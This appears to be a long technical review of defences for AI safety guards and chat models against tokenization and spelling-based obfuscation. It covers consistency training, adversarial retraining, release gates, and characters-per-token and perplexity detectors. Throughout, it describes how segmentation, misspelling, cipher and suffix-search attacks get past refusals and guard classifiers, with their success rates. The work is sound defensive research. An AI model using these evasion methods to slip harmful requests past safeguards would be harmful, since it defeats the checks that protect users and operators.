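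### Misspellings, other attacks and lost accuracy

KL consistency and representation matching each cut unsafe replies to misspelled requests from 19.5% to 1% or less. The models refused misspelled ordinary instructions no more often than before, so they weren't simply refusing everything with a typo. However, they refused 6.4 percentage points more of the safe but suspicious-looking prompts. Training on benign prompts alone raised the unsafe reply rate to 26.5%.

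Results on deliberate text attacks were mixed. The table shows the success rate of an attack that searches for a string to append to the request.

| Model | Untrained (%) | KL consistency (%) | Representation matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5 | 81.6 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5 | 73.5 | 24.5 |

KL consistency made two of the three models easier to attack in this way, while representation matching helped all three. Against a search that edited characters inside the request, KL consistency reduced the attack's success rate on every model, but only from 50.0% to 41.6% on OLMo. Representation matching almost doubled the same attack's success rate on Gemma, from 8.5% to 15.5%. A developer who tested only segmentation attacks would have missed these side effects.

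Every method also reduced the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. KL consistency lowered OLMo's scores by 3.9 points on a general knowledge test, 3.3 on school mathematics and 4.6 on following instructions. Supervised tuning lowered them by 5.8, 12.8 and 18.5. The scores of the two smaller models fell further, and KL consistency lowered both models' instruction-following scores by over 20 points. Representation matching at the last prompt token did well against appended strings, but it cut Gemma's mathematics score from 74.5% to about 20%, and 29% of the resulting model's answers to safe prompts were degenerate, for example a single repeated word.

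### The lost refusal signal

The harmfulness probe helps explain how the training works. Wolf and colleagues call it a refusal probe because the signal it detects at the end of the prompt is the one linked to refusal. Under attack, the probe's accuracy on harmful requests fell from 100% to 31.7%.

They then tested whether this loss causes the unsafe replies. They took 80 attacked prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and added the missing signal back to the model's internal vectors while it generated new replies. The model refused 78.7% of the prompts, and only 5% of its replies were unsafe. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left 92.5% of replies unsafe. So the part of the model that produces refusals still works under attack, but the odd segmentation keeps it from activating.

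Consistency training preserves the signal that the probe uses to detect harmful requests. Without retraining, the original probe caught 92.1% of attacked harmful requests in the KL-trained model and 98.4% after representation matching. It caught only 33.3% in the model trained on benign prompts alone, although that model's internal vectors had become much more stable. These results come from 63 harmful prompts and one model.

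### More segmentations are not more prompts

Since one sentence has an enormous number of segmentations, a developer might hope to train on a few prompts and segment each in more ways. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by reducing the number of distinct prompts to a half, a quarter and an eighth. They added extra segmentations to make up for the missing prompts in only one of two sets of runs.

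With all the prompts, KL consistency reduced attack success from 39.4% to 2.2%, counting sampled replies. With an eighth of the prompts and no extra segmentations, the rate was 6.0%. Using eight times as many segmentations of each of those prompts raised the rate to 20.6% and increased the loss in mathematics accuracy from 15.9 to 25.9 points.

Label preservation may explain why extra segmentations don't help. Every segmentation of a prompt has the same meaning and the same correct response, so training on another one can teach the model to ignore where the text is split, but it adds no information about other harmful requests. A model that fits a few prompts very closely may also handle the rest worse.

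In the runs with extra segmentations, the canonical prompt had less weight in the loss, as little as 1/17 instead of 1/3, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. The version of representation matching that also covers the reply used the same loss weights and barely depended on the number of prompts, with an attack success of 1.3% in both the full run and the run with an eighth of the prompts and extra segmentations. These were all single runs, so it's unclear how far to trust the difference between the methods.

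### Differences between languages

Random segmentations reduce accuracy much more in some languages than in others. Longer inputs explain only part of the difference, and the position of the cuts also matters. When Ghosh and Jyothi repeated their science-question test with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical ones, accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English.

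Languages that the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces per word tend to be more sensitive to changes in segmentation. Widely used languages take up much of the limited space in a shared vocabulary. If a language has few whole-word tokens, its words depend on combinations of fragments, and a new segmentation replaces these with combinations the model has rarely encountered. The amount of training text in each language probably matters too, but Ghosh and Jyothi didn't separate these causes. Within English, the model was also more likely to get a question wrong under a new segmentation if the question had more tokens per word, but this link was weak in Basque and Italian.

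The pattern reverses when a tokenizer splits a language almost into single characters, because the text can then be split in far fewer other ways. An average Kannada sentence has about $10^{9}$ segmentations under Qwen's tokenizer and about $10^{54}$ under Gemma's. Random segmentation reduced Qwen's accuracy in Kannada from 47.4% to 44.1%, and Gemma's from 56.7% to 44.6%. Qwen's accuracy fell less but started lower, so stability alone doesn't show that a model handles a language well.

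Training in English may help other languages a little. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English questions with thirty segmentations of each. Average accuracy on random segmentations across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. But training on thirty identical canonical copies of each question reached 73.7%, so varying the segmentation added only about one point. Accuracy on canonical text also improved, and the relative drop from canonical to random segmentations stayed at about 8.6%. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, which seems to overstate these results. A developer whose guard has to work in Hungarian should include Hungarian variants in the training data and measure accuracy in Hungarian separately.

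### What carries over to a guard with a fixed label

A guard that returns a score has an easier task than a chat model, because its target is a label and not a sequence of tokens. The developer can retokenize the whole input without the entropy cost that affects predicted text. If $z$ is the correct label, a suitable loss over the canonical tokens and $n$ other segmentations is

$$-\log p_\theta(z \mid t_c) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(z \mid t_i).$$

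The developer can add a consistency term that compares the guard's score on each variant with a frozen copy's score on the canonical text. For two labels, the arithmetic is the same as in the refusal example, so a score that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 0.37. In a 2021 precedent cited by Wolf and colleagues, Wang, Ruder and Neubig trained multilingual classifiers on correct labels with a KL penalty between predictions on canonical and randomly segmented inputs.

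The consistency term can use unlabelled traffic, which operators have plenty of. However, it also trains the new guard to copy the frozen guard's mistakes. If the frozen guard misses a harmful message in canonical form, the new one will learn to miss it in every other form. Correct labels can fix such errors, so it makes sense to use both terms where labels exist.

For a generative guard, the developer should retokenize only the message under review. The instructions, the chat template and the verdict should keep their canonical tokenization, or the guard may learn to write "unsafe" as an unusual sequence of tokens that the surrounding program doesn't recognise.

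The label stays correct only if the guard receives the whole text. Deep segmentation can push the end of a message out of the guard's input window. At 3.62 times the usual number of tokens, a 512-token window holds text that would normally take about 141 tokens. If the harmful part of a longer message is cut off, the training example is still labeled "harmful" but no longer contains the harmful text. Developers should sample variants from texts short enough to fit in the window after segmentation, or split long texts and label the parts separately.

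Both harmful and benign training examples need segmentation variants. The chat model trained only on harmful prompts refused nearly half of ordinary instructions, and a guard that saw fragmented text only in harmful examples could learn to treat fragmentation as a sign of harm. That would increase false positives on typos, names and less common languages. The chat models' benchmark losses don't directly apply to guards, which don't need to solve maths problems, but they are a reason to measure misses and false positives on unaltered text before and after the training.

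Training only a small set of extra weights may be enough. Wolf and colleagues also trained a low-rank adapter of this kind while the rest of OLMo stayed frozen. Attack success was 12% when the adapter was trained on evenly sampled segmentations and 49% when trained on identical canonical copies. Later fine-tuning may erode this gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on canonical instructions raised the untrained model's attack success from 40% to 50%, so an operator who adapts a robust guard to local data should probably keep varied segmentations in the training mix.

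The evidence is most direct for guards that use the target's internal activations, since the harmfulness probe is essentially one. Training the target restored most of the probe's accuracy without any change to the probe. The method should also suit a guard behind HiddenLayer's token translation, which routinely gives the guard non-canonical sequences, but nobody appears to have tested the two together.

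Re-encoding already deals with altered tokens for an ordinary guard that receives plain text, so the main hope for this training is that practice with fragments will help with altered spelling. The drop in unsafe replies to misspelled requests supports this, but those substitutions were random, and a search for damaging edits still succeeded on OLMo 41.6% of the time. Sampled segmentations are also limited because their pieces always join to give the correct spelling, so a guard could train on every possible cut of "revolution" without ever receiving "revolutoin".

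## Retraining guard classifiers on altered text

Developers can prepare a guard for misspellings such as "revolutoin" by training it on altered text. They take labeled texts, change the spelling, spacing or characters, and keep the original labels. Unlike sampled segmentations, these examples change the text itself, as ordinary users and attackers do. Developers need to choose the examples carefully, because a poor choice teaches the guard to flag anyone who spells badly.

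### Training on the worst version of each text

Adversarial training concentrates on the alterations that the guard currently handles worst. Let $x$ be a text with the correct label $z$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions of $x$ that keep its meaning. The loss $\ell$ is large when the guard $g_\theta$ gives a high probability to the wrong label. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(g_\theta(x'), z)\right].$$

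For each text, the inner step finds the altered version with the largest loss. The outer step then adjusts the guard's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of these losses.

Suppose a harmful message has three altered versions, and the guard gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 of being unsafe. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, their losses are about 0.11, 0.36 and 1.61. Training on random alterations would often use one of the first two, which the guard already catches. The min-max objective uses the third, which has the highest loss. Once the guard catches that version, a different one may be the worst, so the search has to be repeated.

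No program can try every member of $A(x)$, because the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In practice, developers try a limited number and keep the worst they find, so the guard trains only against alterations that were tried. Developers also have to define $A(x)$ broadly enough that the guard trains on common tricks, but not so broadly that it includes texts whose meaning has changed.

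### Fixed examples and online loops

The approach that needs less compute is to alter part of the training set once, before training starts. The results are easy to reproduce, but after a few passes the guard classifies most of these examples correctly and learns little more from them, even if it still misclassifies text altered in other ways.

An online loop keeps looking for new misses:

1. Alter a batch of labelled texts and run the current guard on the results.
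2. Keep versions that the guard misclassifies, and check that their labels are still correct.
3. Train the guard on these versions, mixed with unaltered text.
4. Repeat with the updated guard.

Each round targets the weaknesses that remain after the previous one. The loop needs more computation than training on a fixed set because every attempted alteration requires running the guard, and often a second model that writes the alteration. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such a loop in *DARWIN* to train a guard called DARWIN-Guard.

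### Checking labels after each alteration

A small change can reverse the meaning of a text, as when a typo turns "the pool is now open" into "the pool is not open". Heavy alteration can make a text unreadable. If an unreadable text keeps the label "harmful", the guard may learn to classify gibberish as harmful.

An altered text should take its label from the original text and never from the guard's own prediction, because that would reinforce the guard's mistakes. Developers then need to check that the label still fits the altered text. Qi and colleagues gave each original and its altered version to a separate 31-billion-parameter model, which kept the pair only if the task and the safety label were both unchanged. It rejected versions that had become vague or acquired a new goal.

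People can do the same job on a smaller scale. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked four native speakers to rate the readability of altered sentences from 1 to 5, and discarded those that scored below 3. They also kept the average share of altered characters below 30%.

Automatic checks may be least reliable on the texts the guard most needs to train on. A checking model that can't read a heavily misspelled sentence will probably reject it, even if a person or a stronger target model could understand it. Developers can look for this problem by reading samples of both the rejected and accepted texts.

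### Why harmless text must be altered too

Suppose developers start with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, all spelled normally. They can add misspelled copies of only the harmful messages or of both kinds. The counts in this table are invented.

| Copies added | Spelling | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Harmful only | Misspelled | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
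| Both kinds | Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Both kinds | Misspelled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If every misspelled message in the training set is harmful, the guard can classify all of them correctly by detecting the misspellings, which is much easier than working out what the messages mean. If misspellings are equally common in harmful and harmless messages, the guard has to use the content.

A guard that learns to treat misspelling as a sign of harm would block many harmless messages in real traffic. If 5,000 of a day's 100,000 messages contain misspellings and only 10 of those 5,000 are harmful, a guard that flags every misspelling will wrongly flag 4,990 messages, mostly from hurried typists, language learners and people who write in dialect. Adding a few altered harmless examples to the training data isn't enough, because misspelling still predicts harm as long as harmful text is more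 common among the altered examples than among the unaltered ones.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose chat model, on only ten examples from their collection of altered toxic text. Its detection rate on two kinds of alteration rose from under 60% to over 98%, which on its own would have suggested that the training was a great success. But the share of normal Chinese text that it wrongly flagged also rose, from 2% to more than 30%, and native speakers who checked its answers found that it still didn't understand the altered text.

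*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same principle to topics and languages. For every subcategory of harmful request, its developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary. They also included each of 46 languages in both the harmful and harmless requests, so that the guard wouldn't treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of harm. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

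### DARWIN-Guard before and after retraining

Qi and colleagues further trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B for 20 rounds. An automated attacker disguised both harmful and harmless prompts and used the guard's verdicts to choose its next attempt. Most of the disguises were rewordings, so the experiment is better evidence about online training than about misspellings or tokenization.

For each prompt, the attacker had up to 20 attempts and stopped at the first version that the guard misclassified. If every attempt failed, the training program used the last one. This is a rough substitute for the inner maximum, because the first misclassified version isn't necessarily the worst.

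The joint loss covers the disguised version $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(g_\theta(\tilde{x}), z)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(g_\theta(x), z)].$$

The first term corrects mistakes on disguised prompts, and the second preserves the guard's performance on ordinary ones. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the two equal weight.

Each round used 500 examples, made up of 250 disguised prompts (25 harmful and 225 harmless) and their 250 originals. Nine tenths of both the disguised prompts and the originals were harmless, so a disguise gave no clue to the label. The whole run used 10,000 examples, only 500 of which were disguised harmful prompts. Finding the disguised examples could take up to 100,000 attempts, plus those spent on prompts that the label check rejected. The training updated all of the guard's weights and ran on a server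 with four H200 GPUs.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the guard caught before and after this training.

| Test set | Qwen3Guard | DARWIN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 52.0 | 90.0 |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4 | 95.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 84.8 | 91.8 |
| HarmBench | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Mean of all nine sets | 84.7 | 95.0 |

S-Eval alone accounts for about two fifths of the improvement in the mean. DARWIN-Guard passed at least as many harmless prompts as the starting model in each of eight test sets, so the gain didn't come from flagging more of everything. It passed nearly 100% of the prompts in six sets of ordinary questions, and 97.6% and 80.0% in two sets of harmless requests that guards often flag by mistake.

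The choice of harmless prompts may partly explain this result. Qi and colleagues took them from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so the guard was trained on this kind of borderline case. Disguising the harmless prompts also mattered. When they were left undisguised, the pass rate fell from 80.0% to 59.0% on the harder of the two borderline sets and from 98.8% to 81.5% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday tasks. Without any harmless examples, the two rates were only 25.0% and 58.2%. With either change, the guard caught more harmful prompts, presumably because it flagged more prompts of every kind.

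To measure the loop's contribution, Qi and colleagues trained other versions with the same budget and number of examples. A fixed training set raised the average detection rate to 89.6%, about half of the full gain. An online loop with an attacker that didn't improve between rounds reached 90.3% or 92.5%, depending on how many methods the attacker started with. The configuration lists a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

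A final test used kinds of disguise that weren't in the training data. The share of these prompts that got past the guard fell from 54% at an early checkpoint to 26% at the end of training. This is a large improvement, but about a quarter still got through even though the attacker couldn't adapt them to the guard.

### Eight alterations in a Russian guard

The Russian guard model from Oblakov and colleagues gives more direct evidence on changes to spelling and characters. They altered both harmful and harmless text, using eight kinds of alteration, and added 38,729 examples to the training data, about 8% of the total. Training took about five and a half hours on one A100 GPU.

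The guard's error rates on altered text differ greatly between alterations, which the overall rates don't show. The first row of the table gives the rates for the same requests before alteration.

| Alteration | In training? | Harmful missed (%) | Harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| All lower case | No | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| All capitals | No | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6 | 19.3 |
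| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| Latin transliteration | Yes | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5 | 26.2 |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7 | 10.7 |

After training on altered versions of both harmful and harmless text, the guard still flagged some harmless text because of its form. Typing on the wrong keyboard layout is an ordinary accident for people who switch between Russian and English, and more than a quarter of harmless requests typed this way triggered a false alarm. The keyboard-layout examples still helped the guard catch harmful requests, because when Oblakov and colleagues removed them from an earlier version's training data, its miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%.

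These results don't show how the altered examples affected accuracy on clean text, because Oblakov and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical guard without them. Khan and P (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Antares-Smaug*, using a small encoder that chooses between labelled options, a task close to a guard's. They added altered copies of 761 training examples to one model's data and unaltered copies of the same examples to another's. The model trained with altered copies was 1.9 points less accurate on clean text, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, so the loss was small and may have been zero.

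In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), classifiers trained on a mixture of plain and altered toxic text generally did better than those trained on either kind alone.

### A release gate

Retraining can improve one error rate and worsen another, so developers need a rule for deciding whether to release the new guard. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk abstract, describes a simple rule under which a new model ships only if recall, the share of harmful texts the guard catches, does not fall and false positives stay within a set limit.

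It is safer to apply this rule separately to each kind of text. Let $R_k$ be the recall on harmful test set $k$, $F_j$ the false-positive rate on harmless test set $j$, $b_j$ the highest acceptable value of $F_j$, and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance for chance variation. The new guard passes if

$$R_k^{\text{new}} \ge R_k^{\text{old}} - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad F_j^{\text{new}} \le b_j$$

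for every $k$ and $j$. The test sets should include unaltered text, each known alteration and some alterations that the developers kept out of training. With an average over all of them, a large gain on inserted symbols could hide a loss on transliterated text.

The developers must choose a new threshold before they run the test. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa guard five times with different random seeds, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A good new guard might therefore look useless at the old threshold. Scores that average over thresholds are a poor substitute for testing at a chosen one. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained a detector of AI-written text on altered examples, and the detector's area under the curve was about 0.998 for simple character changes. For a mixture of character changes, it caught only 59.3% of the texts at a false-positive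 rate of 1%.

The harmless test sets also need to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim added harmless, attack-like prompts to their training data, which nearly eliminated false positives on similar prompts from their own collection. Their DeBERTa guard would have passed a gate that used only the developers' own examples. But at any threshold that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above, it still flagged an average of at least 22.6% of harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

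Small test sets make the decision unreliable. If a guard flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Running the old and new guards on the same texts helps because developers can then look only at cases where the verdicts differ.

Oblakov and colleagues used such a gate for six further rounds of training data, and none improved both error rates on altered text. One round reduced false positives on a difficult set of harmless English prompts from 61% to 20%, and on wrong-layout text from 26.2% to 22.2%. But the miss rate on altered harmful text rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they kept the old guard. A service whose users complain mainly about wrongful blocks might reasonably have chosen the new one. The right tolerance and budgets depend on which errors matter most to the operator, who should set them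 before seeing the results.

### Forgetting, wrong labels and slow updates

Training a guard on examples it missed can undo earlier improvements, because it uses the same weights for old and new cases. Developers call this forgetting, and they usually protect against it by keeping some older examples in every training round and requiring each new version to pass every old test set before release. Forgetting doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for DARWIN-Guard, since its later versions generally resisted earlier versions of the attacker better than its earlier versions did.

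Apparent forgetting may only be a shift in the scores. When Oblakov and colleagues rebalanced their altered examples, the miss rate on wrong-layout text rose from 6.1% to 12.5%, while false positives fell from 35.8% to 26.2%. A higher threshold could have produced a similar change without retraining. Comparing the two guards at the same false-positive rate would show whether the new one is worse at telling harmful from harmless text.

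Wrong labels are a particular problem in an online loop, because the loop selects texts on which the guard and the label disagree. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 altered examples have the wrong label, and that the guard classifies 95% of the texts correctly. It will disagree with the label on 495 of the 9,900 correctly labelled texts and on 95 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 1% of the original examples to 16% of the selected ones. If the guard trains on all the selected examples, it will learn to make 95 mistakes that it wasn't making before.

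This concentration of errors also occurs in practice. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews the harmful prompts its guard apparently missed and concludes that most were mislabelled in the benchmarks. Someone therefore has to review the misses before they enter the training set, and an automated search can produce more of them than people have time to read. The SecWest abstract mentions this burden for false positives in particular.

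One update takes little GPU time (five and a half hours for the Russian guard), but collecting misses, checking labels, choosing a threshold and running the gate usually take much longer. A new kind of alteration may keep working throughout that time, whereas an operator can add a character to a normalisation table almost immediately. Developers of open-weight guards face a further delay because they can't update the copies people have already downloaded. Operators can use misses from their own logs as training data, but only after an attack has got through and someone has found it.

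A finished model can also be edited instead of retrained. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, switched off individual attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. In one toxicity classifier, switching off one head raised accuracy on texts with substituted words by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 79.9% to 68.3%.

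### Why known alterations don't prepare a guard for new ones

A guard can learn to handle one alteration without learning to read altered text in general. If every training example replaces letters according to the same table, the guard can memorise what each replacement stands for. This doesn't help when an attacker uses a different table, because the replacements produce different tokens. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) makes this criticism of classifiers fine-tuned on Chinese text with substituted characters.

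Oblakov and colleagues found the problem by accident. Their training and test programs both imitated typing on the wrong keyboard layout, but treated a handful of letters differently. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test. After the developers matched the two programs and rebalanced the altered examples, the guard missed 12.5%. Other changes to the training may have contributed to the improvement, but the mismatch in a few letters seems to have caused many of the early misses.

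The Polish classifier described in *Baszta* had a similar gap in its training data, which included three kinds of altered text but none with inserted spaces. The classifier scored only 0.41 on a set of hateful sentences with added spaces. Even some of the alterations it had trained on were still among its typical failures.

To measure how far this kind of training carries over, Khan and P trained their encoder on four families of attack and tested it on others. For unseen sentences that tried to steer the model's answer, the attack success rate fell from 33% to 3%. For unseen Unicode changes and long passages of irrelevant text, it fell only from 25% to 20%. Training on character changes alone reduced the success rate of unseen Unicode changes by only 3.7 points.

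The steering sentences varied in wording, but they all named the answer the attacker wanted, so the model could learn that shared feature. Character changes share no such feature after tokenization, because an accent, an invisible character and a look-alike letter each break a word into different pieces. The damage from these changes closely followed the increase in the number of tokens. A model could learn to detect that increase, but words in harmless text are often fragmented too.

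Training on some alterations can help a classifier handle related ones. In the Korean study, a classifier trained on sentences with two alterations each performed fairly well on sentences that combined more. A varied training set should therefore help with new combinations of familiar changes. An adaptive attacker can still look for alterations the training left out. In Khan and P's tests, an average unseen attack succeeded against the retrained model 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 unseen attacks on each text and keep the best succeeded 58% of the time.

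## Flagging suspicious requests from token statistics

Retraining works best against alterations that the developers anticipated. An operator can also look for signs that someone has altered a text, without knowing how it was altered or what it means. Altered words usually break into more and shorter tokens than ordinary words, so a program can look for them by counting tokens. This kind of detector scores each request separately. It can't tell harmful content from harmless content, so a flag means only that the text is unusual for the tokenizer.

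### Characters per token

The simplest statistic is the average length of a token:

$$\mathrm{CPT}(x) = \frac{\text{number of characters in } x}{\text{number of tokens in } x}.$$

A BPE vocabulary has single tokens for most common English words, but the tokenizer has to split enciphered text into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from a famous speech, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens, or about 4.79 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or about 2.09 characters per token.

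The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways, including Base64, reversed text and symbols in place of letters. For each of four tokenizers, they then chose the threshold that best separated plain from encoded prompts: 2.69 for Qwen 3, 2.71 for Llama 3.2, 2.81 for Gemma 3 and 2.92 for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, and at least 99.1% for every encoding. The method worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

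The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. With Gemma's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.4% for four of the five encodings, each tested against the same plain prompts. The identical results suggest that nearly all the errors were false alarms on those prompts. Half the texts in each comparison were plain, so an overall error rate of 0.6% would mean the detector wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the plain ones. The same reasoning gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2. Real rates are probably higher, because Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

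### One altered word in a long message

All five encodings change the whole text, so the 99% figures don't cover a message with only one or two altered words. Suppose a writer swaps two letters in one word of the 613-character speech, and the word now takes five tokens instead of one. The average falls only from 4.79 to 613/132 ≈ 4.64 characters per token. To bring it below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92, the writer would have to alter 21 words this way. In a longer message, the same change to one word would lower the average even less.

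A sliding window reduces the dilution. The detector computes the average over every run of $w$ consecutive tokens and flags the text if any run falls below the threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_j \; \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1} \mathrm{len}(t_i) < \tau.$$

In the toy vocabulary from the start of the report, "revolutoin" ends in five single-letter tokens. A five-token window over them averages 1.0 characters per token, however long the rest of the message is.

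But checking more windows raises the chance of a false alarm. A text of 128 tokens has 124 windows of five. If each harmless window had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.999^{124}$, or about 12%. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but 0.1% per window is also optimistic. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), single-byte tokens, mostly ordinary ASCII characters, make up 18.5% to 21.9% of the tokens in six mixtures of training text. If they were scattered at random, about 6% of five-token windows would contain at least three single-byte tokens. Such a window falls below Gemma's threshold unless its other two tokens have at least 12 characters in total. In practice, short tokens cluster in dates, prices and initials, so some messages would trigger many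 alarms and others none.

Zychlinski and Kainan demonstrate a five-token window on one mixed text but do not report its false-positive rate. Operators who use windows need either a separate, lower threshold for them or longer windows, which bring back some of the dilution.

Counting tokens also misses changes that move a boundary without adding one. When WordPiece split "thenight" into then | ight instead of the | night, the guard no longer received the familiar word "night", but both splits average four characters per token. HiddenLayer's alteration both moves boundaries and adds fragments, so this detector would probably miss some of its altered messages.

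### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how surprising the tokens are, as well as how the text is cut. It runs a language model over the text and computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to guess among 100 equally likely tokens.

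Small errors raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. The average number of characters per token changes much less. If the tokenizer splits "goodd" into "good" and "d", the average falls from 17/4 = 4.25 to 18/5 = 3.6, still well above every threshold in *Broken-Token*. A perplexity filter is therefore more likely than a characters-per-token filter to catch a single altered word, but also more likely to flag someone who types badly.

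*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared about 175,000 ordinary prompts with 1,407 prompts to which an attack program had added strange-looking strings. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones with foreign words, maths, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. A threshold of 1,000 gave an F2 score of 87.2% (a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks). A small classifier that also used the number of tokens reached 94.2%, because the attack prompts were long and most of the false alarms were short. The token count wouldn't help with a short message containing one altered word, which would look just like a false alarm.

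*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set its filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any unaltered prompt in a set of harmful requests. The filter caught practically all the machine-generated attacks. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions when it scored whole prompts, and 8.9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. With windows, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which language model computed the perplexity. But when attackers also optimized their prompts for low perplexity, nearly all got past the whole-prompt filter, while only about 20% got past the windowed one.

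*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) found a similar split. A perplexity filter set to flag about 1% of harmless emails caught 69% to 75% of attacks made of unreadable tokens, depending on the Gemini model, but none written in readable language. Measuring perplexity over windows of 20 tokens worked best on the paper's data. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a windowed perplexity detector flagged none of 100 fluently written attack prompts at any of five thresholds.

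Perplexity can also fail on encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan computed it with three small models, and it didn't clearly separate their plain prompts from the encoded ones until they added a second measure, the number of characters per token. One likely reason is that some encodings are quite predictable. Binary text contains only two digits and spaces, so a model can soon predict the next token easily.

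Calculating characters per token takes one division, since the application has to tokenize the text anyway. Calculating perplexity requires a language model. Google DeepMind notes that the target model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes a prompt, so the filter may add little work, but the check then finishes only after the target has started processing the prompt. Checking beforehand requires running a separate model on every request.

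### When the raw and cleaned scores disagree

When a guard scores both the raw text $x$ and the cleaned text $n(x)$, a large gap between the scores can be a warning sign even if neither reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8, the raw text scores 0.05 and the cleaned text scores 0.6, the message passes. But the guard rated it far more harmful once a few odd characters were removed, which would be strange if they were there by accident.

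Plain subtraction understates changes near zero, so it is better to compare log-odds:

$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{s(n(x))}{1 - s(n(x))} - \log\frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)}.$$

A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 gives $\Delta \approx 4.7$, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.4. A large positive value suggests that the alteration was hiding something from the guard, but a large negative value may just mean that the normaliser garbled the text.

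This signal has a clear advantage over token counts because $\Delta$ is exactly zero when cleaning leaves a Chinese message or a line of code unchanged, however many tokens the text takes. A harmless message full of repaired characters should also get a small $\Delta$, because both versions score low. The operator can also divide the token count for $x$ by the count for $n(x)$. Look-alike letters more than tripled the token count in the detectors that Mady and colleagues tested, so this ratio should be large for that kind of tampering in any language.

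Nobody appears to have measured how well $\Delta$ works for a guard model, but related detectors offer some support. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a separate model to find words that look like replacements, masks them, reruns the classifier and measures how much its confidence shifts. A large shift suggests an attack. In its examples, masking restored the classifier's confidence in the correct label almost to the level for unaltered text. But those attacks replaced whole words, which a normaliser wouldn't undo.

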